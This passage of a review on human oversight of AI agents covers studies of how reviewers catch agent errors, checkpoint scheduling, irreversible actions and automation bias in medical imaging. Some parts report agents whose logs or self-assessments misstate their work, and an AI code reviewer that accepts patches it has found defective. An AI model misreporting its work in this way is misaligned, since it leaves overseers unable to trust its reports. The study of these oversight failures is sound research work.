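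In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) created 500 errors by altering programs so that each one departed from its own documentation but still passed all its existing tests. In their example, a program that should give credit only for exact answers also gives credit for answers with a similar meaning. A reviewer who looked only at the test results, a common check, would catch none of these errors. The reviewers in the experiments were AI models, so the results don't show how many of the errors people would find by comparing the code with the documentation.

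A process check can also fail because the record can be wrong. In the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a participant ordering food read in the log that the agent had put three items in the cart and believed it, but the cart held two.

### Three studies of an agent that uses a browser

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues worked with Magentic-UI, a research tool whose agent can use a web browser, run code and handle files. The tool records each run in a trace, which lists the planned steps, the actions and the agent's reasons for them, with summaries and screenshots. Each of the three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with agents.

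In the first study, participants had an agent do three tasks at the same time: put a pizza in an online cart, collect all the tuna appetizers from a recipe site, and work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Participants could edit the plan, take over the browser and refuse certain actions, so this study mixes earlier review with review of the finished work. Of the 31 attempts that finished, 16 ended with a wrong result: one of nine for the pizza, five of ten for the recipes and ten of twelve for the aquarium.

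In the aquarium task, an error could survive even after someone noticed it. In six runs, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of those three got the right answer. Dissanayake and colleagues, who required a repair for an error to count as caught, would have scored all six as misses. Another participant saw that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway. The researchers recorded whether the final result was right but not how often people objected to good work, so this study has no false-alarm rate.

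The second study dealt only with finished runs. Twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first study, judged whether the agent had answered a question correctly. They could always see the full trace, along with one of three summaries that the researchers had made by hand. One was a flowchart of the agent's steps. Another was a short text with links to the supporting screenshots. The third, called a specification, listed the requirements the answer had to meet and the assumptions the agent had made.

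Participants judged 39 percent of the wrong answers correctly with the flowchart, 52 percent with the linked text and 65 percent with the specification. They misjudged one, two and none of twelve correct answers, respectively. This suggests that the type of summary may matter, but each summary came with its own three questions, so the flowchart's questions may have been harder. For some questions, "insufficient information" also counted as a correct judgement. Participants spent about nine minutes on each wrong answer with the specification, seven with the flowchart and five with the linked text.

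People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had approached the task reasonably. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". He et al. had found the same problem with plausible plans. A flowchart shows reviewers the part of the work most likely to look sensible and leaves out the detail in which a step went wrong.

For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the specification and compared it with the standard trace, using 12 new participants. The new display marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and clicking on it took the reviewer to the relevant part of the trace. Each participant judged four answers with each display, two right and two wrong. They could use the browser freely and had a soft limit of five minutes per answer. The counts in the first two rows are calculated from the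 average accuracy that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report.

| | Standard trace | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers recognised | 13 of 24 (54%) | 13 of 24 (54%) |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 of 24 (8%) | 0 of 24 |
| Time taken when recognising a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence (1–7) after recognising a wrong answer | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |
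| Confidence after accepting a correct answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |

Accuracy rose from 73 percent with the standard trace to 77 percent with the new display, but the whole difference comes from the two correct answers that people rejected with the standard trace. They caught the same number of errors with both displays. They caught them about 40 seconds faster with the new one, although with so few participants the true difference in speed could be zero.

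More troublingly, people using the new display were about as sure of the wrong answers they accepted as of the correct ones. With the standard trace, they were much less sure of the wrong ones, so a firm could have found some of the missed errors by sending low-confidence cases to a second reviewer. This comparison is based on only 11 missed errors per display and needs to be repeated.

The researchers suspect that the green ticks contributed. The ticks were based on the agent's own account, so the display showed one even when the agent mistakenly reported that it had met a requirement. Participants also tended to check the parts that were easy to verify, such as the arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere.

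The catch rate of 54 percent may be higher than it would be in ordinary use. Many participants worked out the answer for themselves in the browser, and several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life. Half of the answers were wrong, so participants had no time to get used to correct ones. The researchers think that participants working out answers themselves may also have reduced the difference between the two displays.

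### A diagram of the agent's steps

Wu and colleagues got a much larger improvement by redrawing the record as a diagram. Their software, Trace2Flow, draws each step of a finished run as a box, with lines showing how information passes from one step to the next. The reviewer can open a box to see the step's inputs and outputs, or run the step again.

The 20 participants used AI agents at least weekly. After a practice task, each judged two or three runs of workplace tasks, such as screening job applicants or sorting news articles. The researchers replayed recorded runs, so everyone assigned the same task saw the same error. In the chat condition, people had the prompt, a progress checklist and the results, and the other condition added the diagram.

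| Error in the run | Chat record | Diagram added |
|---|---|---|
| Agent treated a fictional place in a CV as European | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Prompt mixed up where two groups of articles should go | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Prompt left out a separate sheet for non-fiction books | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Agent saved old customer reviews again along with the new ones | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |
| All runs | 7 of 23 (30%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |

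In two of the runs, the agent followed a faulty prompt. Participants recognised these failures in 5 of 12 sessions with the chat record and 10 of 11 with the diagram. In the other two runs, the agent departed from a sound prompt or misread the material, and participants recognised the failures in 2 of 11 sessions with the chat record and 5 of 12 with the diagram. Both prompt errors also changed the shape of the process, so these results don't establish that diagrams are mainly good for finding bad prompts. When the prompt left out the non-fiction sheet, for instance, the diagram had two branches instead of three, and one participant spotted the mistake by noticing the missing branch.

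The error with the old reviews was also structural, because the agent read them and then didn't use them. The diagram showed this only as a missing connection, which most people overlooked. The fictional place was a factual error. Every step in the diagram looked right, so to catch it a reviewer had to question a single word in a CV.

These results can't show how often people raise false alarms, because every run contained an error, including the practice run. The diagram may therefore have made people more suspicious as well as better at spotting errors. There is some evidence that it helped them understand the work, since they recalled 94 percent of the agent's main steps with the diagram and 78 percent without it, and answered more questions about the process correctly. But people who understand a faulty run better might still report errors in a correct one.

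The participants also had an advantage over many real users, because they had not written the prompts and could compare them with a description of the workplace task. A person who wrote a muddled prompt may bring the same misunderstanding to the review. In the run with the mixed-up articles, the agent had already posted the wrong group to Slack, a workplace messaging service, so in real use even a successful review would have come too late to stop the message.

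### Comparing one source with another

Wu and colleagues watched recordings of the sessions to see what participants had looked at before they decided. Participants might inspect the output, inspect the diagram, or cross-check by comparing information from different sources. For example, they might compare the prompt with the finished spreadsheet, or rerun one step and compare the result.

| What participants did | Failures recognised |
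|---|---|
| None of these | 0 of 3 |
| Output check only | 1 of 10 |
| Diagram check only | 0 of 2 |
| Output and diagram, without comparing them | 4 of 8 |
| Cross-check | 17 of 23 |

Checking only the output worked poorly, partly because people checked whether entries were present and not whether they were correct. One participant saw three CVs in the folder and three entries in the spreadsheet, and assumed that the screening had worked. The participant compared this to a bank statement, where "you assume the summary is correct without checking each entry". An owner who counted twelve invoices and twelve payments would likewise miss the forgery. Long outputs discouraged even this basic check, and one participant skipped the final sheet because it had so many entries.

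Reviewers could cross-check with or without the diagram. Those who compared sources recognised the failure in 6 of 10 sessions with the chat record alone and in 11 of 13 with the diagram. These results don't establish that cross-checking itself raises the catch rate, because participants chose how to review. Careful people may cross-check more and also notice more in general, and some people may have compared sources because they already suspected an error. To test the effect of cross-checking, researchers would have to assign some reviewers to do it and others not to.

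Several things could explain why the diagram raised the catch rate and the display with the ticks did not. People without the diagram had little information about the process, while people with the standard trace in the other study had every action, every screenshot and an open browser, so a new display had less to add. The diagram was also based on the agent's actions, whereas the ticks showed the agent's own opinion of its work. The errors differed too, because a wrong answer to a question about mutual funds or films would not appear as a missing branch in a chart. Finally, the study of the ticks had 24 wrong answers per display, so it could have missed a moderate improvement.

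Either way, the increase from 30 to 65 percent occurred with no change in timing. A researcher who compared approval gates with later reviews could find a difference that large simply because the later reviewers had a better diagram.

### Review before and after code is merged

Programmers who work on the same program have long had to choose whether to review each other's changes before or after committing them to the shared code. In review-then-commit, a colleague has to approve a change before it goes in, as at an approval gate. In commit-then-review, the change goes in at once and colleagues look at it afterwards. They can usually take it out again, but by then other people may have built on it or customers may be using it.

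A slide from the Apache software project, *Commit-then-Review 1998*, recommended committing code before review when the developers were likely to agree anyway. Its reasons included developers' fragmented time and the mismatch between when people worked and when reviews took place. *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* (2023) reports that most projects have since switched to reviewing before committing, although developers still complain that approval is slow. Companies may differ, as *Automatic Patch Linkage Detection in Code Review* (2021) cites a finding that about half of commercial teams review after committing.

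Neither how common each arrangement is nor a simple comparison of projects would show which one catches more errors. Projects that review afterwards often allow this only for developers they trust. If such a project had fewer defects, that might be because its developers made fewer mistakes, not because its reviewers found more of them.

Records of past reviews also leave out the defects that nobody noticed. *Peer Review on Open-Source Software Projects* measured how reviews worked in six large projects, including how long they took, how many people joined in and how many issues they discussed. The number of issues discussed is not a catch rate, which would also require the number of defects missed.

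In *Comparing pre‐commit reviews and post‐commit reviews using process simulation*, Baum, Kortum and colleagues (2017) used a computer simulation of certain software teams, with assumptions they could vary, to compare how the teams performed with review before and after committing. The better choice depended on the team's circumstances, and in many situations the two did not differ enough to matter in practice.

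That result concerns a whole team's performance and comes from simulated reviews. A simulation can show how waiting times and interruptions add up, but how well people find errors has to be measured in real reviews. Baum and colleagues checked their model with practitioners and partly against industry data. In a 2016 comment on Software Engineering Stack Exchange's *Timeline for Review before or after code commit, which is better?*, a user called Tobias B., apparently Baum, described the comparison with real data at that point as very limited. Many of the model's inputs had never been measured in a real project, and with better data the researchers would probably have analysed that instead of building a model. The finding of "no relevant difference" is therefore a reason to doubt that either early or late review is always better, but it doesn't show that they catch equally many errors.

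In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people caught 39 percent of the silent defects in code written by AI, but this measured rate applies only partly to review after the work is done.

Some teams now also have an AI model review finished code, and such a reviewer can notice an error and still accept the work. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) tested Anthropic's models on plausible but wrong patches (small code changes meant to fix a fault). In one setting, the model Haiku accepted 28 wrong patches, even though its own review named the defect in 16 of them. Haiku may have judged that the task didn't require the behaviour in question, but the paper doesn't establish the reason. The models also rejected some correct patches, mostly for behaviour that the official fix shares.

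Similarly, some participants noticed the estimated aquarium price but still ended up with a wrong total. A team that keeps only review verdicts can't tell these cases from errors nobody saw. If it also keeps the comments, a second person could find 16 of the 28 bad patches by reading Haiku's reviews, without having to rediscover the defects.

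## How often should a long task stop for a check?

If a reviewer waits until an agent has finished, a mistake in the second step may have spoiled everything after it. Longer tasks also give an agent more chances to make a mistake. If each step independently succeeds 95 percent of the time, about 40 percent of ten-step runs will contain at least one error (1 − 0.95¹⁰), as will about 64 percent of 20-step runs. Checking after every step would keep errors from spreading, but it would also bring back the constant requests, which people stop reading.

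*The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) measured how far planted false figures spread through a chain of four AI agents that together produced a report. Without checks, 60.7 percent of the false figures survived. An automatic check of the numbers after every handoff cut this to 16.2 percent, while the same check at the end of the chain left 58.4 percent. The researchers attribute the difference to timing alone, but no agent came after the final check to correct what it caught. If that check could have sent the report back, it might have done much better. In 87 of the 266 catches at the handoffs, the check removed the false figure, but the next agent left a gap instead of putting in the right one.

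### A schedule that takes the least time

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, looked for the schedule of checks that gets a task done correctly in the least time. They first watched eight people supervise commercial agents through five tasks each, including booking a trip, editing an image and playing the cooking game Overcooked. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end, but one said of checking every step, "I'd rather do it myself."

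Most participants followed the same sequence. In confirmation, they compared the result with what they expected. If it looked wrong, they read through the steps from the beginning until they found the mistake, which the researchers call diagnosis. In correction, they told the agent what to change, then waited while it redid the work from the faulty step onwards. The mistake was often a mismatch between the agent's log and what it had done. In one run, the log listed a click on July 4, but the screenshot showed July 9.

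The model adds up the time that this sequence takes. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. The expected time to the end of the task is

- T(i, j) = C + P × V(j) + Σ Q(m) × [D(m) + R(m) + V(m − 1)]

C is the time for the check. P is the probability that every step from i + 1 to j is right, in which case the user carries on from j. V(j) is the expected time from step j to the end under the best remaining schedule. The sum covers the runs that went wrong. Q(m) is the probability that step m contains the first error, D(m) is the time to inspect the steps up to m, and R(m) is the time to redo steps m to j. The user is then back at the last good step, m − 1. Zhou and colleagues leave out the time to explain the correction, because users must correct every error under any schedule.

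The formula refers to later parts of the task, so a computer solves it backwards, a method called dynamic programming. In the researchers' example, the five steps have success chances of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85, and confirming a result, inspecting a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time. Once the user has confirmed step 4, the only remaining choice is to check after step 5, which takes one unit. Step 5 fails in 15 percent of cases, and the user then spends one more unit finding the error and another waiting for the agent to redo the step, which puts the user back at step 4. The expected time from that point is therefore V(4) = 1 + 0.15 × [2 + V(4)], which gives 1.53.

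The program then uses this number to compare the two choices after step 3, and so on back to the start. Working through the formula gives these expected times:

| Last confirmed step | Next check after step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | After step 4 | After step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.69 | **7.51** | 7.85 | 8.42 | 8.89 |
| 1 | | 5.50 | **5.48** | 5.77 | 5.94 |
| 2 | | | 3.67 | 3.52 | **3.22** |
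| 3 | | | | 2.96 | **2.39** |
| 4 | | | | | **1.53** |

The best plan is to check after step 2 and again after step 5. It takes 7.51 units on average, compared with 8.96 for checking every step and 9.68 for checking only at the end. These figures exclude the agent's first run through the steps, which takes the same time under any schedule. The early check comes after the two least reliable steps, before the agent builds anything on them. If the user finds an error in step 2, they are back at step 1, and the next check moves to step 3.

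In simulations, Zhou and colleagues found that checks should be closer together when the agent is unreliable and further apart when each check takes a long time. For a 16-step task, their model's schedule has a check after nearly every step if the agent gets 70 percent of steps right. At 99 percent, it has a single check at the end, although about 15 percent of runs would still contain an error. The model counts only time, so finding an error early has no value in it if the work is quick to redo.

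### Faster work, but no catch rate

The researchers then tested the schedule on 48 people, using a simulated agent so they could control its speed and mistakes. The tasks were shopping (8 steps), image editing (12) and Overcooked (16). Each participant did every task once with the model's intermediate checks and once with a single check at the end. The agent made its error at the same point both times, but with a different shopping list or image. A seventh trial contained no error, so that participants wouldn't always expect one.

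Intermediate checks reduced the average time per task by 13.54 percent, from 265 to 229 seconds. People spent more time confirming results but less time looking for errors and waiting for repairs. Of the 48 people, 39 (81 percent) preferred the intermediate checks and 7 preferred a single check at the end.

The time saved depended heavily on where the error was. Intermediate checks cut the time by about 29 percent when the agent went wrong early and by about 2 percent when it went wrong in the middle. When the error came late, the checks added 4.5 percent to the time.

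In ordinary use, the saving could be larger or smaller. The comparison covers only runs with an error. At the accuracy rates the researchers gave the model, about a third of runs would have no error, and intermediate checks would only slow those down. But the first error in a long task is more likely to come early than late, which favors intermediate checks.

Zhou and colleagues report neither a catch rate nor a false-alarm rate. Most participants agreed that intermediate checks had reduced errors, but this is their opinion of a simulation in which the researchers had chosen the agent's errors in advance. The researchers could have used the runs with errors to calculate how often people noticed them under each schedule, and the 48 trials without an error to estimate roughly how often people objected to correct work.

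The result doesn't isolate the effect of timing either. With intermediate checks, people stopped to review more often and had less to look at each time. The average check took 38 percent less time, and the researchers think it was also less mentally taxing. That may help people notice errors, or it may mean they looked less carefully.

### If a check can miss the error

In the model, a person who checks a result always notices an error and never objects to a correct result. But the researchers found that people failed to identify an existing error in 5 of the 40 trials with the eight participants. Two of these were hotel bookings, where it was debatable whether choosing a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport was a mistake. In the other three, all in Overcooked, people saw that something had gone wrong but couldn't find the first wrong step. They had expected the agent to correct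 itself later.

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) analyses a chain of steps with an imperfect check after each one, where the agent tries again whenever the check rejects a step. If q is the share of accepted steps that are wrong, a chain of n steps fails with probability

- 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

Suppose the reviewer catches 60 percent of errors and wrongly rejects 5 percent of correct steps, as in the earlier example with 1,000 actions. If 5 percent of the agent's attempts are wrong, about 2.2 percent of the steps the reviewer accepts will be wrong. Over ten steps, the chance of failure is about 20 percent if the reviewer checks every step, compared with 40 percent without checks and zero with a perfect reviewer.

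People can also catch more errors by checking the same work several times. If each check catches a share h of the errors still present, n independent checks leave a share (1 − h)ⁿ of the original errors. Checks are independent if missing an error in one doesn't make it more likely to be missed in another. The figures below are illustrative and calculated from invented catch rates, not experimental results.

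| Checks of the same work | Errors left |
|---|---|
| Three independent checks, each catching 50% | 12.5% |
| Three checks, each catching 90% of easy errors and 10% of hard ones (half of each) | 36.5% |
| Three checks, each catching all easy errors and no hard ones (half of each) | 50% |
| Three checks, catching 50%, then 30%, then 10% of what remains | 31.5% |
| One thorough check, catching 70% | 30% |
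| Three hurried checks, each catching 30% | 34.3% |

A single check catches half of the errors in each of the first three rows, but the rows differ in whether the checks share a blind spot. If the mailbox owner trusts the printer's name at the gate, at noon and at 5 p.m., the forged payment gets through all three checks. Like a second reviewer, another check adds more if it brings in new evidence, such as from a phone call to the printer.

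The last two rows show that when an owner replaces one careful check of the payments with three quick ones, more errors remain, even though the quick checks are independent. To match the careful check, each quick one would have to catch at least 33 percent of the errors. There is a real risk that each check will catch less when there are more of them, since Anthropic's testers caught a smaller share of dangerous commands after they had answered many prompts.

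Repeated checks also add false alarms. If three independent checks each wrongly stop 5 percent of correct actions, together they stop about 14 percent at least once.

In the schedule that Zhou and colleagues propose, though, the user normally gets only one proper chance to catch each error. Once the user confirms a step, the model treats everything before it as correct, and the user looks for errors only in later steps. If people catch half of the errors they look at, about half will survive, whether the task has two checkpoints or ten. A missed error may produce strange results later, but the user will then look for its cause among the wrong steps.

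Computer engineers have dealt with a similar problem on large scientific machines, which regularly save a copy of their work so that they can return to it after a failure. A crash is obvious at once, but a silent error, such as a corrupted number, may go unnoticed until the machine has saved it in the copy. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) therefore has the machine verify its data just before it saves the last copy in each cycle. The machine may also verify several times between copies, which reduces the work it has to repeat. Engineers have simple formulas for how often to save when failures are obvious. With silent errors, according to *A Backward/Forward Recovery Approach for the Preconditioned Conjugate Gradient Method* (2015), they need dynamic programming to place the copies and verifications, much as Zhou and colleagues do for people.

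In that arrangement, the last saved copy is always correct, but only because the verification finds every error. If a user catches half of the errors, an agent that returns to the last state the user approved may be returning to a mistake.

### Checking more after something goes wrong

The schedule of checks can change during a task. Zhou and colleagues suggest revising the agent's estimated accuracy as it works. If the estimate starts at 90 percent, based on nine successes and one failure, another failure lowers it to 9 out of 11, or 82 percent, and the next checks move closer together.

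Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, make recent errors the centre of their model. A project is always in one of two modes. Either a person directs it with help from AI and decides how thoroughly to check, or the AI works alone with almost no checking. An incident can be a false belief about the project or an invalid action, and each one makes further incidents more likely for a while. For one kind of incident, the rate in their simulations is

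- λ = μ + (1 − e) × M

Here μ is the ordinary rate, M is the extra risk left by recent incidents, and e is the effort spent on checking, from 0 to 1. With no checking, a false belief raises the rate of further false beliefs from 0.35 to 0.75 per unit of time. One unit later, the extra risk falls from 0.40 to about 0.08. Thorough checking removes the extra risk but doesn't change the ordinary rate.

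In the model, the person in charge weighs the quality of the project against the cost of human work, the instability that incidents cause and a fee for each handover. It can be worth taking control after a cluster of incidents and giving it back after a quiet period. The model determines how urgently to switch, not the exact moment, so a takeover may be delayed. It doesn't cover emergency stops.

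The paper has two main theorems about this model. The first shows that a computer can replace the exact memory of past incidents with a sum of simple fading terms, and that the error in the best achievable score shrinks to zero as it uses more terms. The second puts an upper limit on how much is lost because the controller cannot observe the AI's hidden error directly. Both depend on technical assumptions, and neither establishes how many errors a person would notice or whether their checking would prevent the next one.

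Yan and colleagues used real data to test a narrower question, whether past incidents help predict later ones. The data came from 163 sessions with coding agents and 950 runs of a benchmark in which agents face conflicting goals. In both datasets, a model that took earlier incidents into account predicted later ones better than a similar model that didn't. The evidence from the coding sessions is thin, because the 78 sessions set aside for testing contained 52 incidents, and only 23 of those followed another incident in the same session. The researchers call the analysis exploratory, partly because they had already examined the data while choosing their models.

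Better prediction also doesn't prove that one error causes the next. A difficult task could produce several errors that have nothing else in common. Checking more closely after the first error would still make sense, since more are likely, but correcting that error wouldn't necessarily prevent the others.

All the results about handing over control come from simulations. In projects that began with the AI in charge, the share of time under human control rose from 0.9 to 73.6 percent when Yan and colleagues increased how strongly incidents triggered one another from half to one and a half times the standard strength. That share fell from 76.0 to 13.7 percent when they raised the fixed cost of human work from 75 to 125 percent of its standard level. A policy that switched control between the AI and the person scored better than leaving either in charge throughout. But the researchers built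 the benefit of checking into the simulation, so this result can't confirm that real supervisors would achieve it.

The model also assumes that the supervisor learns of incidents promptly. With the forged invoice, nothing seems to have gone wrong until the real printer sends a reminder. A policy that relaxes after a quiet period would give the agent more freedom before anyone had found the error. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that incidents could build up if they are detected late, and that steady supervision may then be worth more.

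### Steps the agent can't take back

The best schedule for saving time relies on redoing faulty work, which doesn't help if the agent has already sent that work to someone. Suppose that step 4 of the five-step example emails a report to a customer. Under that schedule, the user checks after step 2 and not again until step 5, so there is a 10 percent chance that step 3 is wrong when the report goes out. To prevent this, the user has to check after step 3. With that check required and nothing else changed, the best schedule has checks after steps 1, 3 and 5, and the average time rises from 7.51 to 7.82 units, or about 4 percent.

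That still leaves the 15 percent chance that the agent gets step 4 itself wrong, for example by choosing the wrong recipient. In the model, checks come after a step, so a check on step 4 would come too late to stop the email. The user would need to see and approve the finished message before the agent sends it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future work explore mandatory checks for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent seems to be.

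People can review a step after it happens if they still have time to undo it. The mailbox owner can cancel transfers until 6 p.m., so one careful review at 5 p.m. could prevent the same losses as twelve separate approvals, if the owner catches as many errors that way.

An agent can hold one action for a check and continue with others. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), a legal analysis, argues that people must be able to intervene in real time when agents take irreversible actions, for instance by confirming high-impact actions beforehand. It also recommends that the software track which steps depend on one another, so that work unrelated to the held action can continue. The agent could go on booking hotels while the owner phones the printer. The check then delays less work, which reduces the pressure to skip it.

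Placing checks by reversibility requires knowing which actions are reversible. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sorted actions into five classes and tested software that uses the classes to decide when to ask for approval. They applied it to 2,158 recorded runs, including 29 with an attack that they could trace to a particular action. The software would have stopped for approval at the harmful action in all 29, compared with 18 for a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or changes data. It added only nine approval points across 1,209 harmless runs. These figures don't show whether a person would have refused the harmful actions when asked.

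The labels are uncertain. When a reviewer working with AI assistance approved ratings for 148 tools, only 75 matched those in the researchers' registry. Waghmare and Sufi also found that whether people can recover a file or database depends on what the system saved beforehand and what has changed since.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends judging an undo by its consequences, because restoring a file on one computer doesn't retract a version the public has already downloaded. It argues that the harder an action is to repair, the more evidence and independent review it needs beforehand. The owner of the mailbox can easily restore the old account number in the supplier list, but that doesn't recover the €2,400.

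Many small actions can also add up to something serious. *The Controllability Trap* (2026) proposes an "irreversibility budget" for military AI agents. Each action gets a score from 0 (fully reversible) to 1 (fully irreversible), and the agent must stop for renewed permission when the total reaches a limit. If each of the owner's payments scored 0.25 and the limit were 1, the agent would pause after every fourth payment, while sorting messages would hardly count. But if the printer's payment were among the first four, the agent would send it before pausing. The budget therefore limits how much can go wrong between checks, but it can't replace a gate before a single costly action.

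## Does it help to judge the case before seeing the AI's answer?

A reviewer usually sees the AI's answer before forming their own. For example, the mailbox owner reads a request to pay the printer €2,400 at the account ending 4471, then judges whether it looks right. The owner could instead look up the printer's account on an old invoice before opening the request. The payment waits for the owner's approval either way, and only the order of the two judgements differs.

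Seeing the AI's answer before judging the case might affect a reviewer's decision because of two biases. Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion, even when other evidence contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in medicine. Anchoring is the broader tendency to give a final answer close to the first judgement people see, whether or not it came from a machine. Reviewers who judge the case first have an opinion to compare with the AI's answer. But that opinion can also become an anchor, and they may then overrule the AI when it is right.

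Medical imaging is a good place to test this, because a biopsy or years of follow-up can often settle who was right. In radiology, "sensitivity" means the share of diseased cases that a reader identifies (not d'), and "specificity" means the share of healthy cases that the reader clears. To measure how many of the AI's errors readers catch, researchers have to look separately at the cases the AI got wrong, because neither figure measures this.

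### When the machine is wrong

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious they look. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
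|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The inexperienced radiologists corrected the AI's wrong suggestions about as often as they overturned its right ones. Some may have rejected a wrong category and chosen another wrong one, so more of them may have noticed a problem than the table suggests. The very experienced group, who averaged more than 15 years in the job (Imaging Technology News, 2023), did much better but still misjudged more than half of the cases where the AI was wrong.

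The suggestions didn't come from a real AI system, and few clinics would keep using a system that was wrong in 12 out of 40 cases. The two columns also cover different mammograms, so they don't show how many of those 12 cases the same people would have rated correctly on their own.

In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme read 60 cases unaided and, six weeks later, read the same cases with prompts from a commercial AI system. On the 14 cancers that the system had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 percent unaided to 39 percent with the prompts.

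On 14 cases where the system marked healthy tissue, specificity rose from 21 to 39 percent with AI, although automation bias should also cause more false alarms on such cases. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reproduces one of these cases, a normal mammogram with three marks whose suspicion scores were 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers flagged it unaided, but only two did with the marks. The low scores may have reassured them. The readers flagged less with AI than without it in both groups of cases. Since everyone read unaided first, some of that change could come from seeing the cases a second time.

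False marks can still mislead people with less experience. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans, including some on which an AI had wrongly marked an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 such scans unremarkable without the marks and only 7 of 30 with them. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 unremarkable both times. An expert can inspect a false mark and dismiss it but has nothing to inspect when a mark is missing, which may be why the experienced screeners did worse when the machine missed a cancer.

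### Adding the machine after a first reading

Radiologists use AI software in two ways, which *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* describes for lung scans. When the software is a concurrent reader, its marks are on the screen from the start. When it is a second reader, the radiologist reads the scan unaided, then checks the software's marks for anything they overlooked.

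Three studies report both rates, with and without a computer's marks. In *Assessment of the Incremental Benefit of Computer-Aided Detection (CAD)*, experienced readers looked for polyps on bowel scans and saw the marks after a first reading. *Observer training for computer-aided detection of pulmonary nodules in chest radiography* covers chest X-rays. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* covers mammograms, on which the computer marked places for a second look. The d' values below are calculated from each study's averages.

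| | Diseased cases identified | Healthy cases wrongly flagged | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowel scans | 57.5% → 64.4% | 9.0% → 11.0% | 1.5 → 1.6 |
| Chest X-rays, readers could only add findings | 65% → 69% | 21% → 24% | 1.2 → 1.2 |
| Chest X-rays, readers could also withdraw findings | 65% → 66% | 21% → 20% | 1.2 → 1.3 |
| Mammograms | 32.2% → 42.1% | 16.9% → 23.9% | 0.5 → 0.5 |

In three of the four rows, readers found more disease with the marks but also flagged more healthy people, and d' hardly changed. They mostly became more willing to flag people. That can still be worthwhile. Among 100 patients with polyps and 100 without, the marks on the bowel scans would add about seven detections and two false alarms. The increase in false alarms on the bowel scans could be due to chance, as could all the changes on the chest X-rays.

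The chest X-ray example also shows why the rules for changing an answer matter, since readers who may only add findings can't use the machine to correct their own false alarms. None of the three sets of figures shows whether reading the case unaided first works better than seeing the machine's marks from the start, because each compares readers with marks to readers without them.

### Who goes first

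*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared the two orders directly. Nineteen veterinary radiologists examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided which of 33 possible findings each one showed. An AI tool estimated the likelihood of each finding and put a red triangle beside any at 60 percent or more. Eleven radiologists saw the AI's output from the start. The other eight had to record provisional answers before seeing it, and could then revise them.

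Radiologists who saw the AI's answers from the start agreed with them slightly more often, on 91 percent of findings compared with 89 percent for those who judged first. To measure the effect of the red triangle, the researchers compared findings just below and just above the 60 percent line, which should look much alike. Being just above the line raised the chance that a radiologist reported the finding by about 24 percentage points when the triangle was there from the start, and by 11 points when it appeared after a first judgement. The difference came mostly from findings that don't need urgent care. The two groups accepted flags on critical findings almost equally often.

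For the findings on which radiologists usually agree, Fogliato and colleagues also report the radiologists' accuracy separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. Each answer is yes or no, so a radiologist who is correct when the AI is wrong has caught its error.

| | AI's errors caught | AI's correct answers overturned |
|---|---|---|
| AI's answer from the start | 62% | 4% |
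| Own judgement first | 66% | 6% |

These rates give a d' of about 2.1 when the radiologists saw the AI's answer from the start and 2.0 when they judged the case first. Judging first apparently made them more willing to disagree with the AI, but no better at telling when it was wrong. If the AI got 60 of 1,000 cases wrong, radiologists who judged first would catch two or three more of those errors and overturn about 19 more correct answers. The groups were small, so the true effect could easily be larger, smaller or absent. Overall accuracy was 91 percent when the radiologists saw the AI's answers from the start and 90 percent when they judged first, while the AI alone scored 94 percent.

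The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority opinion of 10 to 13 other radiologists, and they deliberately chose X-rays on which those radiologists disagreed. If an AI made the same mistake as the majority, its answer would be counted as correct.

The eight radiologists who answered first rarely changed their answers when the AI disagreed. They revised 70 of 10,560 answers, about 5 percent of those that conflicted with the AI. When they disagreed with it, they were also less inclined than the other group to want a colleague's opinion. *The Devil's Advocate*, which describes an experiment with 30 doctors in rehabilitation medicine, suggests that a possible reason is that advice that comes after a doctor has answered prompts an open comparison with that answer, and senior experts in particular may find the advice threatening.

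Answering first didn't take noticeably longer. The two groups' median times were 139 and 152 seconds per X-ray, and their averages were 189 and 191, but individual speeds varied so much that the study could have missed a real difference.

### Interfaces that make people think

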